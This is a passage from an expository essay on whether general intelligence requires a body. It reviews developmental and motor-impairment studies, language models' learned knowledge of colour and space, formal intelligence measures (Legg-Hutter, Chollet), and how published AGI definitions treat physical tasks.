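The kitten result was hard to replicate too. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues showed toy cars racing on a track to kittens that couldn't walk around. Other kittens rode in a go-cart that they could start by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see the cliff, but kittens with nothing similar to hold their attention did not. So the riders in the original experiment may have failed because they were bored, and walking may help mainly because it makes an animal attend to what it sees. By the late 1970s, researchers on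 adaptation had already largely concluded that self-produced movement helps perceptual learning but isn't essential.

Even if Held and Hein were right about kittens, their result would not show whether a machine needs a body to become intelligent. They tested whether an animal used sight to guide its steps, a skill that only something with a body needs. The kittens that were carried also had bodies, so the experiment tested the effect of moving oneself rather than the effect of having a body. A neural network can also learn from recordings of other robots' movements, as V-JEPA 2 did, whereas a kitten cannot use another kitten's experience of walking.

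### Growing up unable to explore

People who have had severe motor impairments since infancy provide more relevant evidence, because researchers can test their reasoning and language as well as their movements. (Cases like Stephen Hawking's don't help here, because he lost the ability to move only as an adult.)

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles. Children with the more severe forms never walk, and some can never sit without support. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with the disease. Their average scores were at least as high as those of unaffected siblings and other healthy children. This is strong evidence that people can develop normal intelligence without being able to walk around and handle things freely.

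In 1973 Claire Kopp and Julie Shaperman described a boy who was born without limbs and could hardly manipulate objects as a baby, but whose cognitive development was normal. A single clear case is enough to refute the claim that handling objects is always necessary for normal cognitive development, though it can't show what usually happens.

These studies have two limitations. The children in von Gontard's study varied in how much they could move, and those who move least are hard to test because they may be unable to speak or point. More importantly, all these children had bodies. They could feel touch, hunger and pain, move their eyes to choose what to look at, and get other people to bring them things. The studies show that human intelligence can develop with very little physical action, but they can't show whether it could develop without a body. They also don't show what a machine needs,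 since a child inherits a brain that evolved in animals with bodies.

### Motivation, prediction, causes and experience

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that grounding needs a body. They argue that any agent with four particular properties would satisfy five published definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI. They then ask what each property requires.

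| Property | What it requires, according to Ma and Narayanan | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A grounded way to rank some states above others | An agent that tries to earn a certain amount of money online |
| Prediction | Neither grounding nor a body | Language models that people mistake for humans in conversation |
| Understanding causes | Interaction with an environment that has consistent rules | Language models that use software tools and see the results |
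| Learning from experience | A grounded measure of success, and a method for improving | Programs that mastered chess and Go through trial and error |

None of the four requires a body, so they conclude that intelligence doesn't either.

The most serious challenge concerns motivation. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and others trace intelligence to a living body's effort to keep its temperature, energy and so on within safe limits. Damasio described patients who could reason logically but made poor decisions after brain damage cut them off from bodily signals such as a feeling of unease. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that a hard enough set of goals in a rich enough digital environment could play the same role. Their reply seems right in principle. Damasio's patients show that human brains use bodily signals to weigh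 options, but a machine could get its signals about good and bad outcomes from elsewhere. However, nobody has yet shown that a digital environment can provide goals as varied as those of staying alive.

#### Does a chess program count?

Their definition of intelligence is very permissive. A program that learned chess by playing against itself prefers winning positions, predicts where moves will lead, can tell the effects of its own moves from the effects of its opponent's, and improves with experience. It has all four properties within chess, so it counts as intelligent even though it can't do anything else. The argument therefore shows that some intelligence is possible without a body, which few people would deny, but it doesn't show that *general* intelligence is.

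To reach that conclusion, Ma and Narayanan would need one system that has all four properties across a wide range of tasks. Their examples come from separate systems, such as one that predicts text and another that plays Go. Each property may be possible without a body even if the combination isn't. They offer an internet agent as a single system with all four, but it is a thought experiment that assumes an optimal design. Tool-using language models have since come much closer to such an agent, and they are better evidence for the conclusion than the argument from definitions.

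Ma and Narayanan also say that pursuing a reward requires intelligence only if the reward is grounded in real-world utility. Winning at Go has no such utility, yet they use Go-playing programs to show that an agent can learn from experience without a body. They could instead require only that the reward depend on something outside the agent's own symbols, such as the rules of the game. Their position would then be more consistent and would no longer exclude the chess program.

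#### Their concession

Ma and Narayanan think intelligence without a body is possible. They respond to the objection that digital environments carry too little information by conceding that artificial intelligence will probably arise *first* from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is hard to build, but they regard this as a practical obstacle.

They may be conceding too much. Their own imagined agent works in a digital environment, and nobody has to build one from scratch because the internet, programming tools and large collections of software already exist. So far, broad abilities have appeared in language models before they appeared in robots, and robot developers have used those models. The concession is more plausible for physical intuition, such as knowing how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato.

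### What language models know about colour, space and falling objects

Language models are a direct test of how much a system can learn about the physical world without touching it, and they have learned a lot about colour and space.

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how similar colour words are in language models' representations with how similar the colours look to people. The two matched significantly, though the models had learned only from text, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. People blind from birth also learn a good deal about colour from conversation. They know, for example, that two bananas are more likely to be the same colour than two cars are.

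Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) gave text-trained Llama 2 models the names of cities and landmarks, recorded the activity inside the network, and looked for weighted sums of that activity that would give each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, these sums accounted for about 90% of the variation in the positions of places that they hadn't used to fit the weights. The network therefore contained the information in a simple form. This doesn't show how the model uses it, and knowing a city's location on a map is different from being able to find one's way around it.

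A sceptic could reply that such maps relate symbols only to one another. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in 2022 by giving language models a few links to something outside ordinary text. They showed GPT-3 small grids with a marked square, along with the right word for its position, such as "left". The model could then often correctly use direction words that weren't in the examples, and it could do something similar with colours described by numerical codes. It still did fairly well when the researchers rotated the whole grid world so that it couldn't rely on memorised conventions, but it failed when they assigned the words at random. As in Harnad's zebra example, a few grounded words helped the model to ground others. This suggests that a system that has learned the relations from text may need very little direct contact with the world to connect them to it.

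#### Where text falls short

Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings concerned abstract qualities, such as how pleasant a word is, while others concerned the senses or actions with body parts such as the hands and feet. The models agreed well with people on the abstract qualities, less well on the senses, and least well on bodily actions. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual qualities. The results fit the moderate view that language leaves out some bodily knowledge, and suggest that pictures can supply part of it.

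Physical events are harder for AI models to judge. In 2025 researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, a test made up of pairs of videos in which one shows something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. People almost always identified the impossible video, while most models did little better than guessing. The models tested are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones.

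The lack of a body doesn't seem to be those models' problem, because other systems have learned some intuitive physics just by watching. Ma and Narayanan cite work by Luis Piloto and colleagues, whose network was trained on simple animations and then made large prediction errors when shown impossible events. Ma and Narayanan say such systems have learned concepts like gravity, but Piloto's tests concerned more basic principles, for example that objects continue to exist and don't pass through each other. The network also had help separating objects from the background. Meta's V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, did very well on the original, easier IntPhys test after learning from ordinary video.

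More recent failures mostly involve the scene in front of a model. For example, GPT-6 Astra lost track of a refrigerator it had left open. Better memory and perception might fix such failures without changing how the model learns its concepts.

In Fellous and colleagues' collection, the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko reports that human brains handle language and reasoning in separate networks. An AI system's fluent answers about physics are therefore weak evidence of physical reasoning. Testing the system with new arrangements of objects is more informative than talking to it.

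### Learning from experience and learned world models

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems which learn from human data can't easily go beyond what people already know. They think future agents should instead learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the environment rather than from a person's opinion of whether an action looks good. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a system for designing materials could learn from measurements of how strong those materials are.

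Silver and Sutton's main example of success, Google DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, has no body. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. Mathematics suits this approach because the checker gives fast and reliable feedback. An agent that improves someone's sleep would need a sensor, such as a wristwatch, and would have to wait until morning to find out whether its advice worked. The user would carry out the advice, so the agent would not need a body. Silver and Sutton's proposal requires an agent to act and observe the consequences, but only some goals require physical equipment.

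Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues for learned world models. In a 2022 paper, he proposed the kind of planning that V-JEPA 2 later used, in which a system chooses actions by predicting their results. The paper puts more weight on learning by watching, as babies do in their first months, than on learning by interacting. Ma and Narayanan instead associate him with the view that agents should learn in physics simulations.

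LeCun often supports this with an estimate of how much visual data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, that adds up to about 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each receives roughly the same amount, in text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. So vision can supply as much raw data in four years as nearly all the text that people have put online. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, though, and bytes don't measure useful knowledge. The comparison also supports learning from video but not the need for a body, since a camera can record 16,000 hours too.

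Therefore, neither proposal depends on the learning claim. Both could work better with a robot, because a robot can choose what to look at and test its predictions. Fellous and colleagues describe infants and machines learning in two stages, first by observing passively and then by also acting to learn cause and effect. The causal hierarchy theorem explains why the second stage matters, but it applies equally to actions in software.

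### Helpful, easiest or necessary

The claim that intelligence has to be learned through a body can mean that a body helps, that learning through a body is the easiest way, or that it is the only way. People often argue that it is the only way by citing evidence that a body helps.

A body clearly helps a system learn physical skills, and even V-JEPA 2 needed some robot recordings as well as video. There is little evidence so far that bodily experience also improves reasoning about law or algebra. But it would be surprising if it never helped, since people often use spatial ideas to think about abstract ones.

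Whether a body is the easiest way to learn depends on what a system has to learn. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while a large model may train on 30 trillion tokens, about 300,000 times as many. Fellous and colleagues suggest that infants can learn language from so much less because they draw on their bodies and on other people. But blind children and children who can't walk learn to talk from a similar amount of speech, so neither sight nor free movement can account for most of the difference. Children also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which may also explain part of it.

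For engineers, the easiest way to teach a system an ability is the cheapest one that works, even if it uses more data. Internet text costs far less per hour of human experience than data from teleoperating a robot. That could change if robots become common enough to collect data while doing useful work. For now, learning through a body looks like the easiest way to acquire delicate handling, but a harder way to acquire most other abilities.

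The claim that a body is necessary rests mainly on the fact that every agreed example of general intelligence has one. But these examples also share many other features, such as being alive, being made of cells and having a backbone, so they can't show which features matter. Another participant in the workshop, Blake Richards, compares brains and AI systems to birds and aeroplanes, which solve the same problems of lift and friction with different mechanisms. His comparison shows why biology alone can't rule out intelligence without a body, though it doesn't prove that such intelligence is possible.

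A single generally intelligent system that had learned without a body would refute the claim that intelligence has to be learned through one. Some people think today's language models already do, while others deny that these models are generally intelligent, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. Supporters of the claim could make progress by naming an ability that doesn't itself involve moving things and predicting that no system without a body will acquire it. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the workshop, comes close to such a prediction. He expects human-like AI by the mid-2030s and says it will need to learn continually and have some form of embodiment. He will be wrong about embodiment if a system that has only ever worked with software learns continually and reaches the abilities he describes.

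## Measuring generality when systems have different bodies

Testing whether a body makes an AI system more general requires a way to measure generality, and the result depends on whether the body counts as part of the system. Early testers of human intelligence also differed over how much the body should count. Legg and Hutter (2007) recount in *Universal Intelligence* that Francis Galton's tests included reaction times and physical coordination. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first in the modern style, focused on mental tasks such as remembering digits and defining words.

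### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn this description into a formula for the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in *E*.

- π is the agent, represented by its policy.
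- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal, so one kitchen with two different goals counts as two environments.
- *V*(π, μ) is the value the agent achieves in μ, meaning the total reward it collects on average. No environment pays out more than 1 in total.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
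- *E* is the set of all environments that keep to this limit on rewards and that a computer could simulate in principle.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so some have to count for more. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

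The formula gives higher scores to systems that do well in a wide range of environments. IBM's Deep Blue played chess superbly but would fail in almost every other environment. A very basic learning program, which mostly repeats whatever action has earned the most reward after each observation, would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

### Why a body doesn't change the score

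In this framework, actions are symbols from a finite set that stays the same throughout the test, such as "left", "right", "up" and "down". The environment determines what each symbol does. In one environment "up" moves a cursor, and in another it raises a robot's arm. Legg and Hutter see no evidence that any physical process is impossible to simulate in principle, so they count the physical world as one of the environments.

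The sum therefore already includes both the cursor environment and the arm environment, even if no one connects the agent to an arm. Connecting one changes which environment the agent is in, but not the policy π, the value π would achieve in any environment, or the complexity of any environment, so the score stays the same. For example, Deep Blue needed a person to move its pieces, but a mechanical arm would not have raised its universal intelligence.

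An agent with a small set of symbols can still control a complicated body by using several symbols for each command. A sequence of six symbols from a set of four can encode 4⁶ = 4,096 commands, more than the 2,187 joint combinations of a seven-jointed arm. The robot's software, which is part of the environment, decodes each sequence.

None of this contradicts the reach claim, which compares a world where the system controls an arm with one where it doesn't. Universal intelligence combines the system's performance in those two worlds and every other into one number. Universal intelligence also differs from empowerment, which can rise when an agent gains a useful gripper even if its policy is very poor. Practice with a body can still affect the score indirectly. If engineers retrain a neural network on robot recordings, they get a new policy, which may score higher or lower.

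### The agent that fails in the kitchen wins

Suppose, unrealistically, that only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8, and that the most complex is a physical kitchen. A desk agent does very well in the two simpler environments but achieves nothing in the kitchen. A household agent does fairly well in the simpler environments and very well in the kitchen.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Desk agent's value | Household agent's value |
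|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Online form | 5 | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Physical kitchen | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total score | | | 0.141 | 0.113 |

The desk agent scores 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.141, and the household agent scores 0.7/8 + 0.7/32 + 0.9/256 = 0.113. The desk agent scores higher, although most people would call the household agent more general because it copes with all three environments. Even perfect performance in the kitchen would contribute only 0.004, too little to offset the household agent's 0.031 deficit in the other two environments.

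The kitchen has so little weight because it is complex, not because it is physical. A database of the same complexity would have the same weight, while a crude description of a room with a heater and a thermometer might be short enough to give the room a large weight.

Describing a real kitchen takes far more than 8 bits. If its shortest description took 1,000 bits, perfect performance there would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the general objection that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex.

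That objection may go too far, because complex environments also far outnumber simple ones. Suppose the example contained nine different kitchens, each with a complexity of 8, and the household agent achieved 0.9 in all of them. It would then narrowly outscore the desk agent, 0.1410 to 0.1406. Mastering one kitchen adds almost nothing to an agent's score, but the small gains add up if it can cope with any kitchen, which fits the idea of generality quite well. The problem remains, though, because the total still depends on how much weight kitchens have as a group.

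Legg and Hutter speculate that people might not score especially high on their measure compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is set up to process signals from human sense organs. People do best in rich physical settings, and each such setting has a low weight in the measure when taken by itself.

### Nobody can compute the weights

The complexities of 3, 5 and 8 are made up, and nobody can replace them with the true values because *K* is not computable. No program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that universal intelligence is computable only asymptotically, as the limit of better and better approximations, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

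One approximation would test an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and use a measure of complexity that includes the simulation's running time. A detailed simulation of spilling water runs slowly, so this measure would probably reduce the weight of physical environments further. Errors in how simulators model contact between objects would also affect the test.

A second problem is that complexity depends on the reference machine. Switching to another machine raises each complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. This limit is the same for every environment, but it can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a different reference machine has a physics simulator built in. Describing the kitchen now takes 2 bits, the game 4 and the form 6. The desk agent's score falls to 0.070 and the household agent's rises to 0.280, even though neither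 agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter would object that a machine with a built-in physics simulator isn't a natural choice. They expected that switching between *simple* machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to identify the simplest one. Leike and Hutter later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this kind of intelligence score is entirely subjective. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore treats the weights as something the evaluator must choose.

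Universal intelligence is useful for showing that a body and a policy are separate things. But it can't rank a particular robot above a particular chatbot, because choosing a different reference machine could change the result.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is always relative to a scope, meaning a stated range of tasks, so it has no single absolute scale. He adds that the value of each task is a subjective choice. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, which is general by human standards, but would die on Venus or in interstellar space.

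He also objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's score is the average over all tasks in the scope of

task value × skill level × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system contains before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution missing from both the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. The skill level is a threshold the evaluator sets in advance, and a system that can't reach it gets no credit for that task.

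Suppose two robots learn to pour coffee, a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. Both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.7 of experience to reach the threshold, and the second needs 0.3. With the task value and the skill level set to 1, the first robot scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5 and the second scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.

This measure treats physical competence very differently than a success rate does. The pre-programmed spray-painting robot scores almost nothing, however many cars it paints, because it learns nothing. The humanoids in the Mercedes-Benz factories had weeks of extra training for their job. An evaluator would need to know how much they learned from that training, and how much they already knew, before calling them intelligent in Chollet's sense.

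The measure counts experience by the amount of information received rather than by hours, so a robot isn't penalized for being slow. Chollet mentions time, energy and risk as other resources an evaluator could include. Risk seems especially important for physical tasks. A robot that breaks no glasses while learning to wash them is better than one that breaks twenty, even if both receive the same amount of useful information.

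*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already argued against including efficiency in the definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat *more* intelligent just for having a smaller brain. But their example concerns computing resources, and their own measure does reward agents that learn quickly from data. The main disagreement is over who decides which tasks matter.

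### Putting physical tasks in the scope

Chollet's formalism can accommodate physical tasks, since the possible responses may be the movements of an animal or robot. But a fair comparison between systems can include only tasks that all of them can learn. A text-only model can't learn to wash a pan, so under this rule a comparison that includes washing pans is invalid and can't show that the model is less intelligent than a robot.

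An evaluator could ignore the rule and count every unlearnable task as zero. Suppose a text-only model scores 0.8 on desk tasks and 0 on physical ones, while a robot scores 0.5 on both. If physical tasks make up a fraction *p* of the scope and all tasks have equal value, the model's average is 0.8 × (1 − *p*) and the robot's is 0.5. The model is ahead if physical tasks make up less than 37.5% of the scope, and the robot is ahead if they make up more. Anyone who reads the result can at least see the choice of *p*, unlike the choice of reference machine in universal intelligence.

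Scoring unlearnable tasks as zero also confuses learning ability with hardware. If two robots run identical software but one has a gripper too weak to open a jar, the weaker robot scores zero on that task even though its software learns just as well.

Hardware can also reduce what software has to learn, as when soft rubber fingers mould themselves to a mug. The fingers' effect resembles that of prior knowledge, but Chollet's formula leaves it out because it counts only what the learning program contains. Chollet was more interested in abstract reasoning, and his test consists of puzzles with coloured grids. He set aside low-level reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, as too specific to matter unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. Evaluators comparing robots would have to decide whether to count the fingers as prior knowledge.

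### The model, its tools or its body

Both measures require a decision about what counts as part of the system. In animal research, the body often biases test results. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test that relies on sight could underestimate them. Researchers who see the body this way would count only the model as the system. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, count hardware as part of an agent's architecture, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, even though this resembles saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

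No published experiment seems to have compared these boundaries on one model with two robots, so this example uses invented numbers. A test has 10 desk tasks and 10 kitchen tasks. Model A can control either a rover with wheels and a camera but no arms, or a robot with two arms. Model B controls the two-armed robot. The software tools include a connection to the lights and the coffee machine.

| What the test covers | Model A, rover | Model A, two arms | Model B, two arms |
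|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| The model with its tools | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| The model with its tools and body | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

If the test covers only the model, or the model with its tools, the choice of robot makes no difference and model A is slightly more general than model B. If the test also covers the body, there are three systems to rank, and model A is in both the best and the worst of them. Someone who saw only the results for "model A, rover" and "model B, two arms" might wrongly conclude that B is the better model.

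The line between a tool and a body isn't always clear. The model that ran HomeBody's humanoid called ready-made skills such as grasping, much as it might call a web search. If an evaluator counts anything the model can call as a tool, the robot is a tool too. It would be clearer to list exactly which equipment the system had during the test.

The interface between model and body also affects the result. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did better with hand positions than with joint angles on the same hardware. In universal intelligence terms, the two interfaces are different environments, so a fair comparison of models must use the same interface as well as the same robot.

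Whether the system is the model alone or the model together with its robot matters even more for a measure of learning. Suppose a model needs 200 attempts to learn to open jars with one robot, then only 20 with another robot that has different hands. If the model is the system, it has learned two tasks in 220 attempts instead of 400, which is good evidence that it can generalise from one body to another. If each robot is a separate system, the second started with most of the solution, so its quick learning adds little to its score on Chollet's measure, and the same behaviour is no longer evidence of generality.

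The best boundary depends on what somebody wants to know. A homeowner needs the success rate of the whole robot, because even a capable model can't open a jar with a weak gripper. A robot maker choosing between models should keep the robot the same, as the butter-delivery test did by giving people and models identical controls. To find out how general a model is across bodies, researchers would have to test every model on every robot. The invented table has no result for model B with the rover, so nobody can tell whether two arms would help both models equally or whether model A is better at using them.

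## Whether definitions of general intelligence should count physical tasks

A chatbot that drafts good contracts but can't fill a kettle may be generally intelligent under one definition and not under another. Published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) disagree about whether physical tasks count, though companies and forecasters often use the term as if it marked a single point in the development of AI. Supporters of the definition claim think physical tasks must count, so they wouldn't call any system without physical competence generally intelligent. No experiment can settle this, because the question is how to use a term, but a definition can suit some purposes better than others.

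### What each definition requires

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper about military technology. He described AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included running a mine and piloting an aeroplane, so he had physical work in mind. But he wrote of replacing human brains, and a system that flies a plane through its electronic controls replaces the pilot's brain without having hands. When Burnell and colleagues quote his definition, they leave out the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem less concerned with physical work than it was.

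In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Stevan Harnad's total Turing test, from around 1990, requires a robot that can do everything people do among real objects and other people, in a way nobody can distinguish from a person's. Harnad meant it to test whether a machine has a mind, so it is stricter than most definitions of AGI.

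OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A lot of valuable work is physical, so this could be read as requiring robots. "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, doubts that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But the closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, when the division was training a robot hand.

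OpenAI's definition requires a system to do "most" valuable work, not all of it, so a system could meet it without doing physical tasks if desk work makes up over half of the total. Whether it does depends on whether work is measured by hours or by wages. Suppose everyone works the same hours, four out of ten workers have desk jobs that pay $50 an hour, and the other six have physical jobs that pay $25. Desk work is then 40% of the hours but 57% of the wages.

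"Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, by which Morris and colleagues mean non-physical ones. An "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

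Morris and colleagues hold that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. But their grid doesn't show that extra generality, because its "general" column covers only non-physical tasks, even in the 2025 version. They point out that robots' physical abilities lag behind AI's other abilities, but this is only a reason to expect AGI to take longer if the definition includes physical tasks. They also accept that a system may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. If so, a body would be important for building an AGI but not part of the definition.

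Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test ten areas, such as reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory. Each is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. By their count, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its actuators and sensors.

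Their ten areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's scores on different tests correlate. Psychologists who developed the theory also list abilities involving touch and bodily movement, so excluding these was Hendrycks and colleagues' own choice. One of their tests comes close to a physical task, since it measures how quickly and accurately a system can move a pointer, such as a virtual mouse.

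DeepMind's 2026 framework draws a different boundary from "Levels", although three people, Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, contributed to both. In it, Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties. One is generation, the ability to produce outputs, which includes motor control, described as controlling a body or robotic actuators. But they leave touch, smell and temperature out of their detailed list, though they expect these senses to be useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing.

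In this framework, a system that scores below the median of a sample of adults on any faculty has a significant weakness. Whether lacking a body puts a system below the median for generation depends on how an evaluator combines the scores, which Burnell and colleagues leave open. Suppose the median adult scores 50 on each ability, and a system without a body scores 95 for text and 90 for audio. For action, it scores 90 for controlling a computer, 90 for using tools and 0 for motor control, an average of 60. Its average across text, audio and action is about 82, well above the median. If the evaluator instead requires at least 50 on every ability, the system fails because of its motor control score.

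The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with good track records, excludes most physical work from its definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, replaces a general description with specific tests. For its "weakly general" AI, a single system has to:

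- pass a typed Turing test,
- answer 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous sentences correctly,
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam,
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

To count as "general" under Metaculus's definition, an AI system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, do well in a wide range of exam subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions "when equipped with appropriate actuators". The last phrase means that the AI can use a body somebody supplies and doesn't need one of its own.

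### Grading three imaginary systems

Three example systems illustrate the practical effect of these differences. The first is a desk expert that outperforms 90% of professionals at all desk work, but has no robot and nobody to help it. The second is the same desk expert with a robot that completes ordinary physical tasks only half the time. The third is a household robot that cooks and cleans as well as a good housekeeper. It is slightly better than the average adult at conversation, memory and everyday reasoning, but it is weak at mathematics and has no professional training.

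| Definition | Desk expert | Desk expert with unreliable robot | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Probably, by operating connected machines | Probably | No |
| Harnad's total Turing test | No | No | Possibly, since many people are weak at mathematics |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if desk work is most valuable work | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Expert AGI | Expert AGI | Probably Emerging AGI, the level below Competent |
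| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, if it passes in all ten areas | Yes, on the same condition | No, because of mathematics |
| Burnell and colleagues: at or above the median in all ten faculties | Depends on how motor control counts | Depends on how motor control counts | Depends on how much mathematics lowers its reasoning score |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Yes, if it can also learn the video game | Yes, on the same condition | No, because of the SAT |
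| Metaculus, "general" | No, unless someone supplies a robot it can use | Probably not | No, because of the exam subjects |

The unreliable robot lets the desk expert do things it couldn't do before. With a second try, for example, the robot succeeds 75% of the time if its failures are independent. But adding the robot doesn't clearly change whether the system counts as generally intelligent under any definition. Under a yes-or-no definition, an improvement like this changes the result only if it moves the system past the threshold.

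The household robot fails mainly because it lacks mathematics and professional knowledge, as many adults do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare systems with a well-educated adult. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with top professionals in every desk job, a standard no single person could meet. Someone who cooks and keeps house well but can't do algebra would fail both standards, yet few people would deny that they have general intelligence. These definitions are therefore better for identifying a very capable machine than for setting the minimum for general intelligence.

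The verdicts would be harder to reach if the desk expert could hire people. Morris and colleagues classify services in which humans do the work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, as general but "No AI". On that view, an AI that hires a cleaner gets no credit for the cleaning. It could still get credit for finding, instructing and paying the cleaner, which are desk work.

### Aliens, brains in vats and Stephen Hawking

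The best-known recent argument against requiring a body comes from *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that large language models already have it.

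Johnson, writing for the university, describes the tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues think current models meet both. They think the highest tier, revolutionary scientific discoveries, requires more than almost anyone achieves.

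Chen and colleagues regard the demand for a body as a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that people would consider a bodiless alien that communicated by radio intelligent, and likewise a brain kept alive in a vat. People would also be deeply impressed by something that answered every question correctly but never moved. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice, and nobody thought less of his intelligence for it. Chen and colleagues conclude that general intelligence doesn't depend on the ability to move.

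Chen and colleagues add that humans also lack abilities that other species have. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and people don't consider themselves less intelligent because they can't. The comparison is partly fair, but Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what *humans* can do, so a missing human ability weakens their argument more than a missing octopus ability does.

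The imaginary cases don't all show the same thing. Someone who heard an intelligent message from space would credit the sender with intelligence before knowing whether it had a body. This shows that people can recognise intelligence without seeing a body, but the sender might still have one and be able to make things with it. If the listener learned that the sender had no body, the case would be closer to the one in dispute, but someone who thinks intelligence requires a body might then no longer consider the sender intelligent.

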